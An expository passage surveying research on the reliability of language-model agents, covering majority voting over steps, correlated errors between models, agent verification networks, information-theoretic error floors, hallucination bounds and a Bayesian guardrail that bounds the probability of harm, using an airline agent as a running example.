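Evans and Schulman found a limit on the noise that any circuit can tolerate. A gate with error rate ε passes on at most a share (1 − 2ε)² of the information that reaches it about any one input of the circuit. Gates with k inputs can multiply the number of paths from an input to the output by k at each layer. If k(1 − 2ε)² is at most 1, the extra paths cannot make up for the loss, and no circuit can reliably compute a function of many inputs. For three-input gates, this happens at an error rate of (1 − 1/√3)/2, or about 21%. Between 17% and 21%, three-way majority fails, but this limit does not rule out other designs. Wider gates tolerate more noise. By Sun's formula, a five-way majority gate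 can reduce errors if its own error rate is below about 23%. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) extends this line of work to receivers that decode noisy messages with unreliable parts.

Developers of language-model agents have an advantage over von Neumann because ordinary software can count the votes and almost never miscounts. With ε close to zero, adding votes can make the error rate as low as the developer wants, provided the votes are independent and each is wrong less than half the time. The advantage disappears if a second language model has to decide whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing. Its mistakes then limit the reliability of the whole system, as the majority gate's mistakes did in von Neumann's design.

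### Voting until one answer leads

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. When earlier researchers asked leading models for a whole solution at once, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

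The system, called MAKER, instead makes separate calls for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. For each move, the system does the following.

1. It asks the model for the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It counts any other reply as one vote for exactly that move and position.
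4. It repeats this until one answer has k more votes than any other, and then adopts that answer.

The chance that the right answer wins can be calculated as in the *gambler's ruin* problem, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time until she has won or lost a fixed number of coins. In the worst case, all wrong votes go to the same answer. The right answer's lead then rises by one with probability p and falls by one with probability 1 − p with each vote, and voting stops when the lead reaches +k or −k.

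Take any sequence of votes that ends in a win. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) · (1 − p)^w. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that ends in a loss, with probability p^w · (1 − p)^(w+k). The winning sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has exactly one such partner, so the same ratio holds between the total probabilities of winning and losing. These add up to 1, which gives

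probability that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. For k = 3, the probability of a wrong decision is about one in a million per step, which leaves only a 34% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. For k = 4, that chance is 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so k = 5 would be enough for a task 99 times as long.

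The next table gives the smallest lead, k, needed to complete all 1,048,575 steps without a mistake at least 95% of the time. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average.

| Error rate per call | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 25% | 16 | 32 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |
| 49% | 421 | about 21,000 |

Voting on single steps takes much less computation than voting on longer pieces of work. A vote that covers m steps supports the right answer only if all m are correct, and wrong votes scatter over many different answers. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, voting on m steps at a time multiplies the computation by (1/p)^(m−1), where p is the probability of getting a single step right. With p = 0.99, the factor is 2.7 for pieces of 100 steps and about 23,000 for pieces of 1,000.

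### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models' error rates on random samples of moves. The rates hardly changed with the number of disks, and small models without extended reasoning did about as well as more advanced ones. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models by thousands of dollars. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B would have been even cheaper, but its hosting service was less dependable.

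Short replies from gpt-4.1-mini were wrong on about one move in 1,000. At that rate, the formula gives a 35% chance of a perfect run for k = 2 and 99.9% for k = 3. The researchers used k = 3, which required more than three million calls, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round of votes, so the first three rounds accounted for nearly all the calls.

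The researchers acknowledge that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle. They used the puzzle because it isolates *execution*, the ability to follow a known plan, and because each move is easy to check.

### Steps that voting cannot fix

The formula uses the same value of p for every step, as if all steps were equally hard. It holds for any single step with that step's own p, because separate calls with the same prompt are independent draws from the model. But p can vary greatly between steps, and the average is a poor guide to p on the worst steps.

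If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time at some step and the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting with k = 3 succeeds only 23% of the time, and with k = 10 only 1.7%. More votes make the result worse because they identify the model's most probable answer more reliably, and that answer is wrong. One such step among a million is enough to make most runs fail. If the wrong votes are spread over several answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, but it still has to be the most probable.

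A developer cannot easily rule out such steps by sampling. Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. By the rule of three, the model could still get up to about 0.03% of moves wrong twice, or some 300 in the full puzzle.

Some moves in the full run were unusually hard. If all moves had been equally hard, one or two would have started with two wrong votes. The actual number was much higher when the researchers counted long replies and repaired malformed ones, and it fell when they discarded both kinds. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive.

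It took 18 votes to decide move 10,241. In the published examples of its two wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one and chose the same illegal move. The answers differed only in where they placed the disk afterwards, so they counted as separate answers and split the wrong votes. The right answer won, but the wrong one would have been harder to outvote if the model had described the result of the illegal move consistently.

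*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the method on a puzzle with harder steps. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces trade places on a row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again contained the optimal strategy. Most results come from 50 runs.

| Model | n | Moves | One call per move | Voting with k = 3 | Voting with lookahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
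| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the 288-move puzzle but never solved the 255-move one, so length cannot explain the failures. The model made almost no mistakes on most moves, but for n = 15 it failed some moves more than half the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, similarly concludes that such tasks tend to either go well or fail badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will happen.

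The last column shows a remedy for cases where the first votes on a move disagree. The system has the model continue for eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and then votes among the versions of the disputed move in these longer answers. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. However, if all the first votes agree on a wrong answer, the system accepts it without looking ahead.

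Both experiments also give the model its steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to remove this assumption, using agents that split a multiplication into parts and voted on how to split it. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. An airline's agent has to work out its steps as it goes, because each depends on what the last tool returned. It can still vote on an action before carrying it out, so that it issues a refund only once. Exact matching works for comparing votes on a tool call with a flight number and a date, but not on a message to a customer.

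For a 20-step booking with a 1% error rate at each step, the chance of at least one mistake is 18% without voting and about 0.002% with k = 3. If one booking in 20 contains a step where the agent misreads the rulebook 60% of the time, always in the same way, the same voting leaves a failure rate of about 3.9%, nearly all from these misreadings. Voting also cannot supply information that the customer left out, which limits every policy.

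### Different models with the same mistakes

Pushkin and Abbé found that different models have difficulty with largely different moves. This suggests that a vote among several models could get the hard moves right, but measurements on ordinary questions are less encouraging.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was slightly higher for models from the same company, and more accurate models tended to share more of their mistakes.

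In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one. Weaker models probably also outvoted the best one on some questions.

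*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves a limit on the accuracy of any system that returns one of its models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing a model for each question. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, the system's accuracy is at most 1 − β.

Developers usually measure how often pairs of models fail together, but this does not determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and any two of them fail independently. With these same pairwise statistics, the three never all fail at once if the third fails exactly when the other two disagree, but they all fail on a quarter of the questions if it fails exactly when the other two agree.

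Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, so β, the share of problems that every model fails, was 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. β was 7.9% on programming tasks and 12.7% on graduate-level science questions without answer options. These figures are based on few cases, and the 95% interval for MATH-500 runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A faulty answer key would also inflate β, because it marks correct answers as wrong.

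A low β does not guarantee that combining models will help. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and for 96.7% of questions at least one model was right. When Chen asked GPT-5-mini to pick a model for each question, it picked the overall best model every time, so accuracy did not improve. Three trained methods did little better or worse. The questions apparently gave little indication of which model would be right when the best ones disagreed.

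### Networks of agents as error-correcting codes

Besides voting on the same question, agents can check different parts of an argument. One may check a single step while another checks whether several steps fit together. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses such systems using the theory of *low-density parity-check codes*, which protect digital messages against lost bits. These codes include many small checks, each recording whether the sum of a few bits is even or odd. If exactly one bit in a check is missing, the receiver can work it out from the rest. Recovering that bit may leave another check with only one bit missing, so the receiver can repeat the process.

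In the version for agents, the bits are *subclaims*, such as the steps of a proof, and each is either valid or flawed. Agents assess individual subclaims, and verifiers test small groups of them. The theory allows three kinds of failure: an agent may abstain, a verifier may return no verdict, and a message between them may get lost. It assumes that everything that does arrive is correct.

A typical verifier passes a group only if all its members are valid, so a single check can certify them all. When a group fails, the result identifies the flawed member only if all the others are already known to be valid.

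Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik give the example of a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic slip in step 3. The agents confirm steps 1 and 2 but abstain on 3 and 4. One verifier passes steps 1 and 4 together, which certifies step 4. Another rejects steps 1 to 3 together, and since 1 and 2 are valid, the flaw must be in step 3. A third verifier times out, but this does not affect the result.

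If the agent for step 2 also abstains, the rejection could be due to step 2 or step 3, and neither step can be settled. The two steps then form a *stopping set*. Further rounds of messages do not help, but an additional check does. If a verifier passed steps 1 and 2 together, that would certify step 2, and the earlier rejection must then be due to a flaw in step 3. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that extra checks remove all stopping sets up to a given size if each of those sets contains at least one step that some check settles.

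For very large networks with random connections, the theory predicts the share of subclaims that stay unresolved. The simplest case uses parity checks, with each subclaim in three checks and each check covering six subclaims. Let a be the share of agents that abstain, and x the probability that a subclaim's message to a check is still unresolved. A check can settle a subclaim if it knows the other five, which has probability (1 − x)⁵. The message stays unresolved if the agent abstained and neither of the subclaim's other two checks settles it, so the next value of x is

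a · (1 − (1 − x)⁵)².

If 40% of agents abstain, repeating this calculation drives x to zero, and nearly every subclaim gets resolved. If 45% abstain, x stops falling at about 0.36, and 32% of subclaims stay unresolved. The *recovery threshold* between these two outcomes is 42.94%. Near it, a small improvement in the agents can greatly increase the share of subclaims the system resolves.

Real verifiers rarely compute parities, and verifiers that pass a group only when all of it is valid have no such clean threshold. With these verifiers, some subclaims generally stay unresolved even if every verifier returns a verdict and no messages are lost. In one calculation with a few missing verdicts and lost messages, the unresolved share of messages leveled off at 9.5% for valid subclaims and about 13% for flawed ones. The effect of failures also depends on whether messages or verdicts are lost. In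 a parity network where 40% of agents abstained, losing 10% of messages left 33% of subclaims unresolved, compared with 15% when 10% of verdicts were lost instead.

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik tested these predictions on simulated graphs and did not run any language models. The simulations matched the predictions well when the network had few short loops. With many short loops, up to 4.7 times as many subclaims stayed unresolved as the theory predicted.

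The theory assumes there are no confident wrong messages or failures with a common cause, which voting also fails to correct. If the agent for step 3 had wrongly declared it valid, the verifier's rejection would have contradicted three confirmed steps, and the method has no rule for resolving a contradiction. The assumption is reasonable for a program such as Lean, which checks formal proofs mechanically, but much less so for a language model that judges whether an airline's agent followed the rulebook.

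Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik recommend auditing a sample of verdicts and using the theory only if wrong verdicts are negligible compared with the target error rate. Even showing that wrong verdicts are no more frequent than the target requires auditing as many verdicts as there would be episodes in a direct test of the agent.

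## Error that no model can avoid

A customer asks an airline's agent to move her to the Friday flight, but there are four flights on Friday and her message fits each equally well. An agent that books one without asking will be wrong three times out of four. Neither a larger model nor voting will help, because the message does not identify the flight she wants. Information theory gives lower bounds on this kind of error that hold for every model.

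### Measuring missing information

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a quantity Y is before anyone observes it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y), summed over all values y.

Four equally likely flights have an entropy of 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. If 97% of customers want the same flight and 1% want each of the other three, the entropy is only 0.24 bits.

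The *conditional entropy* H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X. The *mutual information* is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

If every customer also says whether she wants to arrive before noon, and two of the four flights do, her message provides 1 bit of information about the right flight and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty.

Nothing the agent does with the message can increase this amount. If a model computes its output Z from X alone, perhaps with random choices of its own, the *data-processing inequality* states that I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Once X is known, Z adds no information about Y, because the model's random choices have no connection to Y. X and Z together therefore provide I(X;Y). This total also equals I(Z;Y) plus whatever X adds once Z is known, which cannot be negative, so I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y). An agent that summarises the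 customer's message may lose the detail about noon, and it cannot recover a flight number that she never gave.

### From missing bits to an error rate

Fano's inequality converts missing information into a minimum error rate. Suppose there are M possible answers and the agent's answer Z is wrong with probability P. Someone who knows the right answer wants to describe it to a colleague who has seen only Z. She can first report whether Z is right, which takes

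h(P) = −P · log₂ P − (1 − P) · log₂(1 − P)

bits on average. If Z is wrong, M − 1 answers remain, and picking out the right one takes at most log₂(M − 1) more bits. This description removes all uncertainty about Y, so the uncertainty that remained after seeing Z was at most

h(P) + P · log₂(M − 1).

By the data-processing inequality, that uncertainty is also at least H(Y|X). Hence H(Y|X) ≤ h(P) + P · log₂(M − 1).

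With 1,024 equally likely answers, the agent needs 10 bits to identify the correct one. If its input provides only 5, its error probability P must satisfy h(P) + P log₂ 1,023 ≥ 5, where h(P) is the binary entropy of P. Since h(P) is at most 1 and log₂ 1,023 is just under 10, P is at least 40%. Solving the inequality exactly gives a minimum of 40.3%.

The actual minimum depends on what the 5 bits are about.

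| What the input reveals | Information | Lowest possible error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A group of 32 answers that includes the right one | 5 bits | 96.9% |
| The right answer in half of all cases, and nothing in the rest | 5 bits | 50.0% |
| A suggestion that is right 59.7% of the time and otherwise a random wrong answer | 5 bits | 40.3% |

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) prove in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* that the pattern in the last row attains Fano's bound exactly. In the middle row, the agent can detect when it is guessing, but its answer alone does not show this, which wastes about one bit. If it could abstain, it would answer half of the requests and make no errors.

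### A ceiling for each task

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses these quantities to define a *reliability ceiling* for any task in which a model turns a prompt X into an output. Let Y be the target output. The ceiling is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

the share of the uncertainty about Y that the prompt resolves. The proof applies the data-processing inequality twice. The model's internal state depends only on the prompt, and its output depends only on that state, so neither can contain more information about Y than the prompt does. This holds for any architecture and any amount of training. For the customer who mentions noon, the ceiling is 50%.

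The same missing information limits how low the loss can go in training. A model's expected loss equals the conditional entropy H(Y|X) plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution of outputs and the model's. More data and more parameters can reduce only the divergence.

Majumdar divides the gap below 100% into a *resolvable* part, which someone could close by giving the model more context, and a *subjective* part, which concerns matters with no settled answer. If C₁ is the resolvable context and C₂ the subjective one,

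1 − R* = I(C₁;Y|X) / H(Y) + I(C₂;Y|X,C₁) / H(Y).

The equation holds only if the prompt and both kinds of context together determine the output. Any remaining randomness in the output adds a third term.

Suppose the agent answers a complaint, and the target is one of eight equally likely replies, which amounts to three bits. The complaint settles one bit, which flight it concerns. The booking record settles another, whether the customer gets a refund. The third depends on which of two apologies sounds more sincere, and readers disagree about that. The ceiling is 33% without the record and 67% with it. Majumdar proves that extra context raises the ceiling by I(extra context;Y|X)/H(Y). This increase never exceeds the resolvable part if the extra context bears on the output only through that part. Retrieving documents, calling tools and asking the customer all work this way.

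Under this classification, a model can in principle reach 100% accuracy on arithmetic and formal proofs, and on factual questions if it has enough context, but not on creative writing. Majumdar illustrates this with benchmarks on which the leading models' scores have levelled off. The scores levelled off near the maximum on mathematics, but well below it on most writing benchmarks. This pattern fits the theory, but inconsistent grading of the writing would also produce it.

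The ceiling is a share of uncertainty, not the highest accuracy a model can reach. If 99% of customers want a refund and nothing in the messages distinguishes them from the other 1%, the ceiling is zero, but an agent that always gives a refund is right 99% of the time. With a ceiling of 50%, accuracy can reach 89% on a question with two equally likely answers, but only 59.7% on one with 1,024 equally likely answers.

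The ceiling can also be low when nothing is wrong. If there are 1,024 equally good ways to word a confirmation, the prompt leaves 10 bits open, but any of these replies would satisfy the customer. Majumdar therefore derives an error floor that allows for several correct outputs. Let N be the largest number of possible targets that a single output can match acceptably, L the length of the output in tokens, and V the size of the vocabulary. Then

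error rate ≥ (H(Y) − log₂(2N)) / (L · log₂ V) − R*.

For a one-token answer with 1,024 equally likely values and 5 bits of information available, this again gives a lower bound of 40% on the error rate if only one target is acceptable. The bound falls to 10% if each output matches eight targets, and to zero if each matches 16.

For ordinary text, the floor is usually vacuous. A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most 1,561 bits. If its entropy is 300 bits, the first term is at most 19%, so any ceiling above 19% makes the floor vacuous. Computing the floor also requires the joint distribution of prompts and correct outputs, and Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly.

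### Information that a model has but does not use

An agent can fail even if its input contains everything it needs. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound…*, study questions that require several facts from different parts of a long text. Each fact is a *hop*, since the model needs it to find the next one. They apply Fano's inequality to the output of a single call. Let β be the entropy of the answer given the question and text, which they call the *information demand*, and K the entropy of the model's output, its *capacity*. For equally likely answers, they derive

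accuracy ≤ (K + 1) / β.

Accuracy must therefore fall once demand exceeds K + 1. Wan and colleagues call this an "accuracy cliff", although the formula gives a more gradual decline. With a capacity of 200 bits, accuracy can still reach 91% when demand is 10% above the limit.

A more serious difficulty with applying the theorem to these questions is that the text determines the answer, so the entropy of the answer given the text is zero and the bound permits perfect accuracy. In the experiments, β instead stands for difficulty, which the researchers assume grows in proportion to the length of the text and exponentially with the number of hops. They fit four parameters, including the capacity, separately for each prompting method. Each fit uses only 24 average scores, so a close match shows that accuracy declines in a regular way, but not that a limit on output information causes the decline.

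The measurements are useful without the theory. Wan and colleagues wrote 7,200 synthetic questions with one to four hops and texts of 500 to 10,000 tokens. They tested two Qwen3 models on them, one with 8 billion weights and one with 14 billion. The table shows the larger model's scores on four-hop questions. A score of 1 means the answer matches the right one word for word.

| Length of text (tokens) | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Vote over five attempts | Several calls (InfoQA) |
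| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4,000 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 8,000 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

InfoQA, the method in the last column, splits a question into single hops and makes a separate call for each. Asked about a film by the person who wrote *Dune*, it first finds out who wrote *Dune*. It then puts the name into the question, discards its earlier reasoning and continues with the shorter question. No single output has to cover every hop, so the limit on one call no longer applies to the whole task. InfoQA averaged 0.86 across all questions with two to four hops, compared with 0.75 for voting. Its score fell to 0.78 when it kept its earlier reasoning, and to 0.65 when it did not split the question. Many of the remaining errors occur when the rewritten question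 omits a condition, such as a date.

Karim and colleagues show more directly that a model can encode an answer and fail to give it. In one task, the prompt assigns a word to each of two labels, with filler text after each assignment, and then asks for the word that belongs to the first label. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 cases right. When the researchers repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, it got 399 right, although the repetitions added no new information. In a version with 256 tokens of filler, when the model chose the wrong word, a linear classifier could identify the right one from the model's internal activations 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. A high error rate therefore does not prove that information is missing.

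### Facts seen once in training

A model can also lack information that was missing from its training data. If asked for a stranger's birthday, it may give a plausible but false date, which researchers call a *hallucination*. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive a lower bound on the rate of such statements from the facts that occur exactly once in the training data.

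Facts that occur only once in the training data show how much the data leave out. If someone removes a training example at random, the chance that its fact appears in no other example is the share of examples whose fact occurs only once. The *Good-Turing estimate* uses this share as the probability that the next example from the same source will contain a new fact. If 20% of the examples contain a fact found nowhere else in the data, about 20% of further examples will contain a new fact.

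A model that predicts such text well must give some probability to new facts. Kalai and Vempala express this as *calibration*. In a calibrated model, all the statements given the same probability are, together, as common in the model's output as in real text. The model in the example must therefore put at least about 20% of its probability on statements it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

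With probability at least 99%, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen once, minus three terms:

- the model's miscalibration
- 300 times the ratio of true to false statements
- about 7/√n, where n is the number of training documents.

In an example with a million documents and a million false statements for every true one, a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate of at least 19.3%.

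The theorem assumes that the documents are independent, that each states at most one fact, and that the stated facts are true. It also assumes that the model generates text without a prompt. Most importantly, all unseen statements must be equally likely to be true, and equally common on average. This excludes arithmetic and anything else that a model can work out from a pattern. The bound is also low for facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles. Models have often invented article titles, but Kalai and Vempala conclude that these errors are not statistically inevitable, and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

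### Generating statements and judging them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". They relate a model's errors to a simple test. An examiner presents a valid statement half of the time and a random false one otherwise. If there are E possible false statements, the test accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Without prompts, and with V valid statements,

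error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − V/E − calibration gap.

The calibration gap is the difference between how often the accepted statements occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training distribution, which contains only valid statements.

1. The model gives each accepted false statement a probability above 1/E. The share of false statements that the test accepts is therefore at most the probability that the model generates one of them.
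2. The share of real text that the test rejects is at most the probability that the model generates a rejected statement, plus the calibration gap. The valid statements among these have a probability of at most 1/E each, or V/E in total, and the rest are false.
3. These two shares add up to twice the misclassification rate, because the test uses valid and false statements equally often. Their sum is therefore at most the model's error rate plus V/E and the calibration gap.

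For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the researchers also derive a lower bound on the error rate, assuming that each right answer is an independent, uniformly random choice. The bound is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data, minus 2/E, the calibration gap and (35 + 6 · ln N)/√N, where E is the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. If the share is 20%, each person has 364 possible wrong dates and the model is calibrated, the error rate is at least 7.7% with a million examples and 19% with a billion. A calibrated algorithm can achieve an error rate close to 20%, so the bound can hardly be improved for large datasets.

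Calibration is a reasonable assumption at the end of pretraining, when a model has learned only to predict text. If a model gave the accepted statements too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would reduce the training loss, so training tends to correct the error. Later training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

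### Abstaining or looking things up

A finished product can therefore avoid false statements. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it is not calibrated in the sense of the theorem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. An airline customer who hears "I don't know" still needs help, and an agent that avoids false answers cannot reduce its abstention rate below some minimum.

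Developers often reward models for guessing rather than admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right answer earns one, so the model raises its expected score by guessing only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of this work published in *Nature*, also distinguishes one-off details, which cause unavoidable errors in pretraining, from recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not.

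The airline's agent can usually look up the fact. Once it has read the reservation, it doesn't matter whether the booking date occurred in its training data. But if a search finds nothing, the agent again has to choose between guessing and abstaining.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model will very probably hallucinate if it produces any statements outside its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. They keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If one in a million of them is true, then on average only one in a million of the model's new statements is true, however it chooses them. This assumption limits the result because it excludes reasoning. For example, an agent that adds a fare and a fee it has never seen together produces a new statement, and it can be right every time.

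### Proofs that give no rate

Some researchers use the theory of computation to show that error is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses a diagonal argument. It starts with any list of models that a computer program can generate and a list of all possible inputs. It then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first input, the second on the second, and so on. Every model on the list therefore makes at least one mistake.

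The *halting problem* is the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer it for every program. Suppose a model always answered yes or no and was wrong in only finitely many cases. A programmer could add a table with the right answers for those cases, and the result would be an algorithm that Turing proved impossible. Any model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases.

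Neither proof implies anything about how often an agent fails in use. The diagonal argument guarantees one error per model, under a definition of truth designed to produce that error, and users may never send the input that triggers it. Even infinitely many failing inputs can have a combined probability below one in a billion. The halting proof also requires the model to answer yes or no, so it does not apply to a model that may decline to answer.

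### Finding requests that need more information

An error floor is useful to an airline if the airline can calculate it from its own requests. Suppose its agent fails on 8% of requests, and the airline wants to reduce this to 2%. In 100 of 1,000 requests, the customer's message and the booking record fit two flights equally well. An agent that books without asking will choose the wrong flight in about 50 of these cases, so its error rate cannot be much below 5%. The airline therefore knows, before paying for any of them, that a better model, more training and more votes will not reach 2%. The agent can remove this floor by asking those 100 customers which flight they mean.

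Removing the lower bound on error does not make the agent reliable. When the agent has all the information, Fano's inequality allows any error rate from 0% to 100%, and the model that failed 400 times out of 400 had the answer in its prompt. The airline still needs a test that puts an upper bound on the error rate to show that it is now below 2%.

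## A Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

A test measures how often the airline's agent fails across many requests, but not whether the cancellation it is about to make will leave a customer without a seat. Barber and colleagues proved that no useful method can bound the risk of every individual case without further assumptions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes a list of theories about how the world works, one of which is true, although nobody knows which. From this it derives an upper bound on the probability that a particular action causes harm. A program called a *guardrail* can compute the bound before each action and reject the action if the bound is too high.

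### Theories and their weights

A *theory* here is a rule that gives a probability to every possible observation. The *prior* is the probability that each theory has before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' rule turns it into the *posterior*, the probability of the theory given the data:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) · P(data | theory).

Each theory also gives a probability of harm for any action the agent might take. Bengio and colleagues propose using the highest probability given by any theory that is still plausible. This is a compromise between averaging the probabilities, weighted by the posterior, and taking the highest one overall. They compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right. Averaging is like a vote, which fails if that expert is in the minority. Listening only to the most pessimistic expert is safe, but some expert will object to almost anything.

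Suppose the airline has just replaced its reservation system. A customer has booked the same flight twice by mistake, and the agent is about to cancel one of the bookings. The harm would be that she loses both. The airline initially considered three theories equally probable and has since seen three such cancellations, all harmless.

| Theory | Probability of harm | Prior | Probability of three harmless cancellations | Posterior | Posterior × harm |
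| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bookings are separate | 1% | 33.3% | 97.0% | 49.1% | 0.5% |
| The system sometimes merges them | 2% | 33.3% | 94.1% | 47.6% | 1.0% |
| The system usually merges them | 60% | 33.3% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

The average probability of harm is 3.4%, the sum of the last column. If the airline accepts a risk of up to 5%, the cancellation looks safe. A cautious airline would also consider that three cancellations are little evidence, and that harm is more likely than not if the third theory is true.

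### Independent data

The first result assumes that observations are independent draws from the true theory. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory. It then picks the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's probability of harm as its bound. In the example, this is the third theory, so the bound is 60% and the guardrail rejects the cancellation. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

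1. Each observation multiplies the odds between the true theory and a rival by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two theories, which is positive if they differ. The odds in favour of the truth therefore grow without limit. (For an infinite list of theories, the paper relies on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949.)
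2. From some point on, the true theory always has the highest posterior.
3. Call the cautious theory c, the true theory t, and their probabilities of harm h(c) and h(t). Since t has the highest posterior, P(t) · h(c) ≥ P(c) · h(c). Since c has the highest product, P(c) · h(c) ≥ P(t) · h(t). Dividing by P(t) gives h(c) ≥ h(t).

The proof requires a finite or countable list of distinct theories and a positive prior for the true one. It does not establish how much data is enough. If the second theory gave a 5% chance of harm instead of 2%, it would have the highest product after three harmless cancellations. The bound would then be 5%, even if the third theory were true and the real risk were 60%.

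The odds of the true theory against a rival grow faster the more their predictions differ. If the first theory is true, its odds against the third typically more than double with each cancellation, but its odds against the second take about 740 cancellations to grow tenfold. This delay matters little, because the first two theories give nearly the same probability of harm.

### Data that depend on the past

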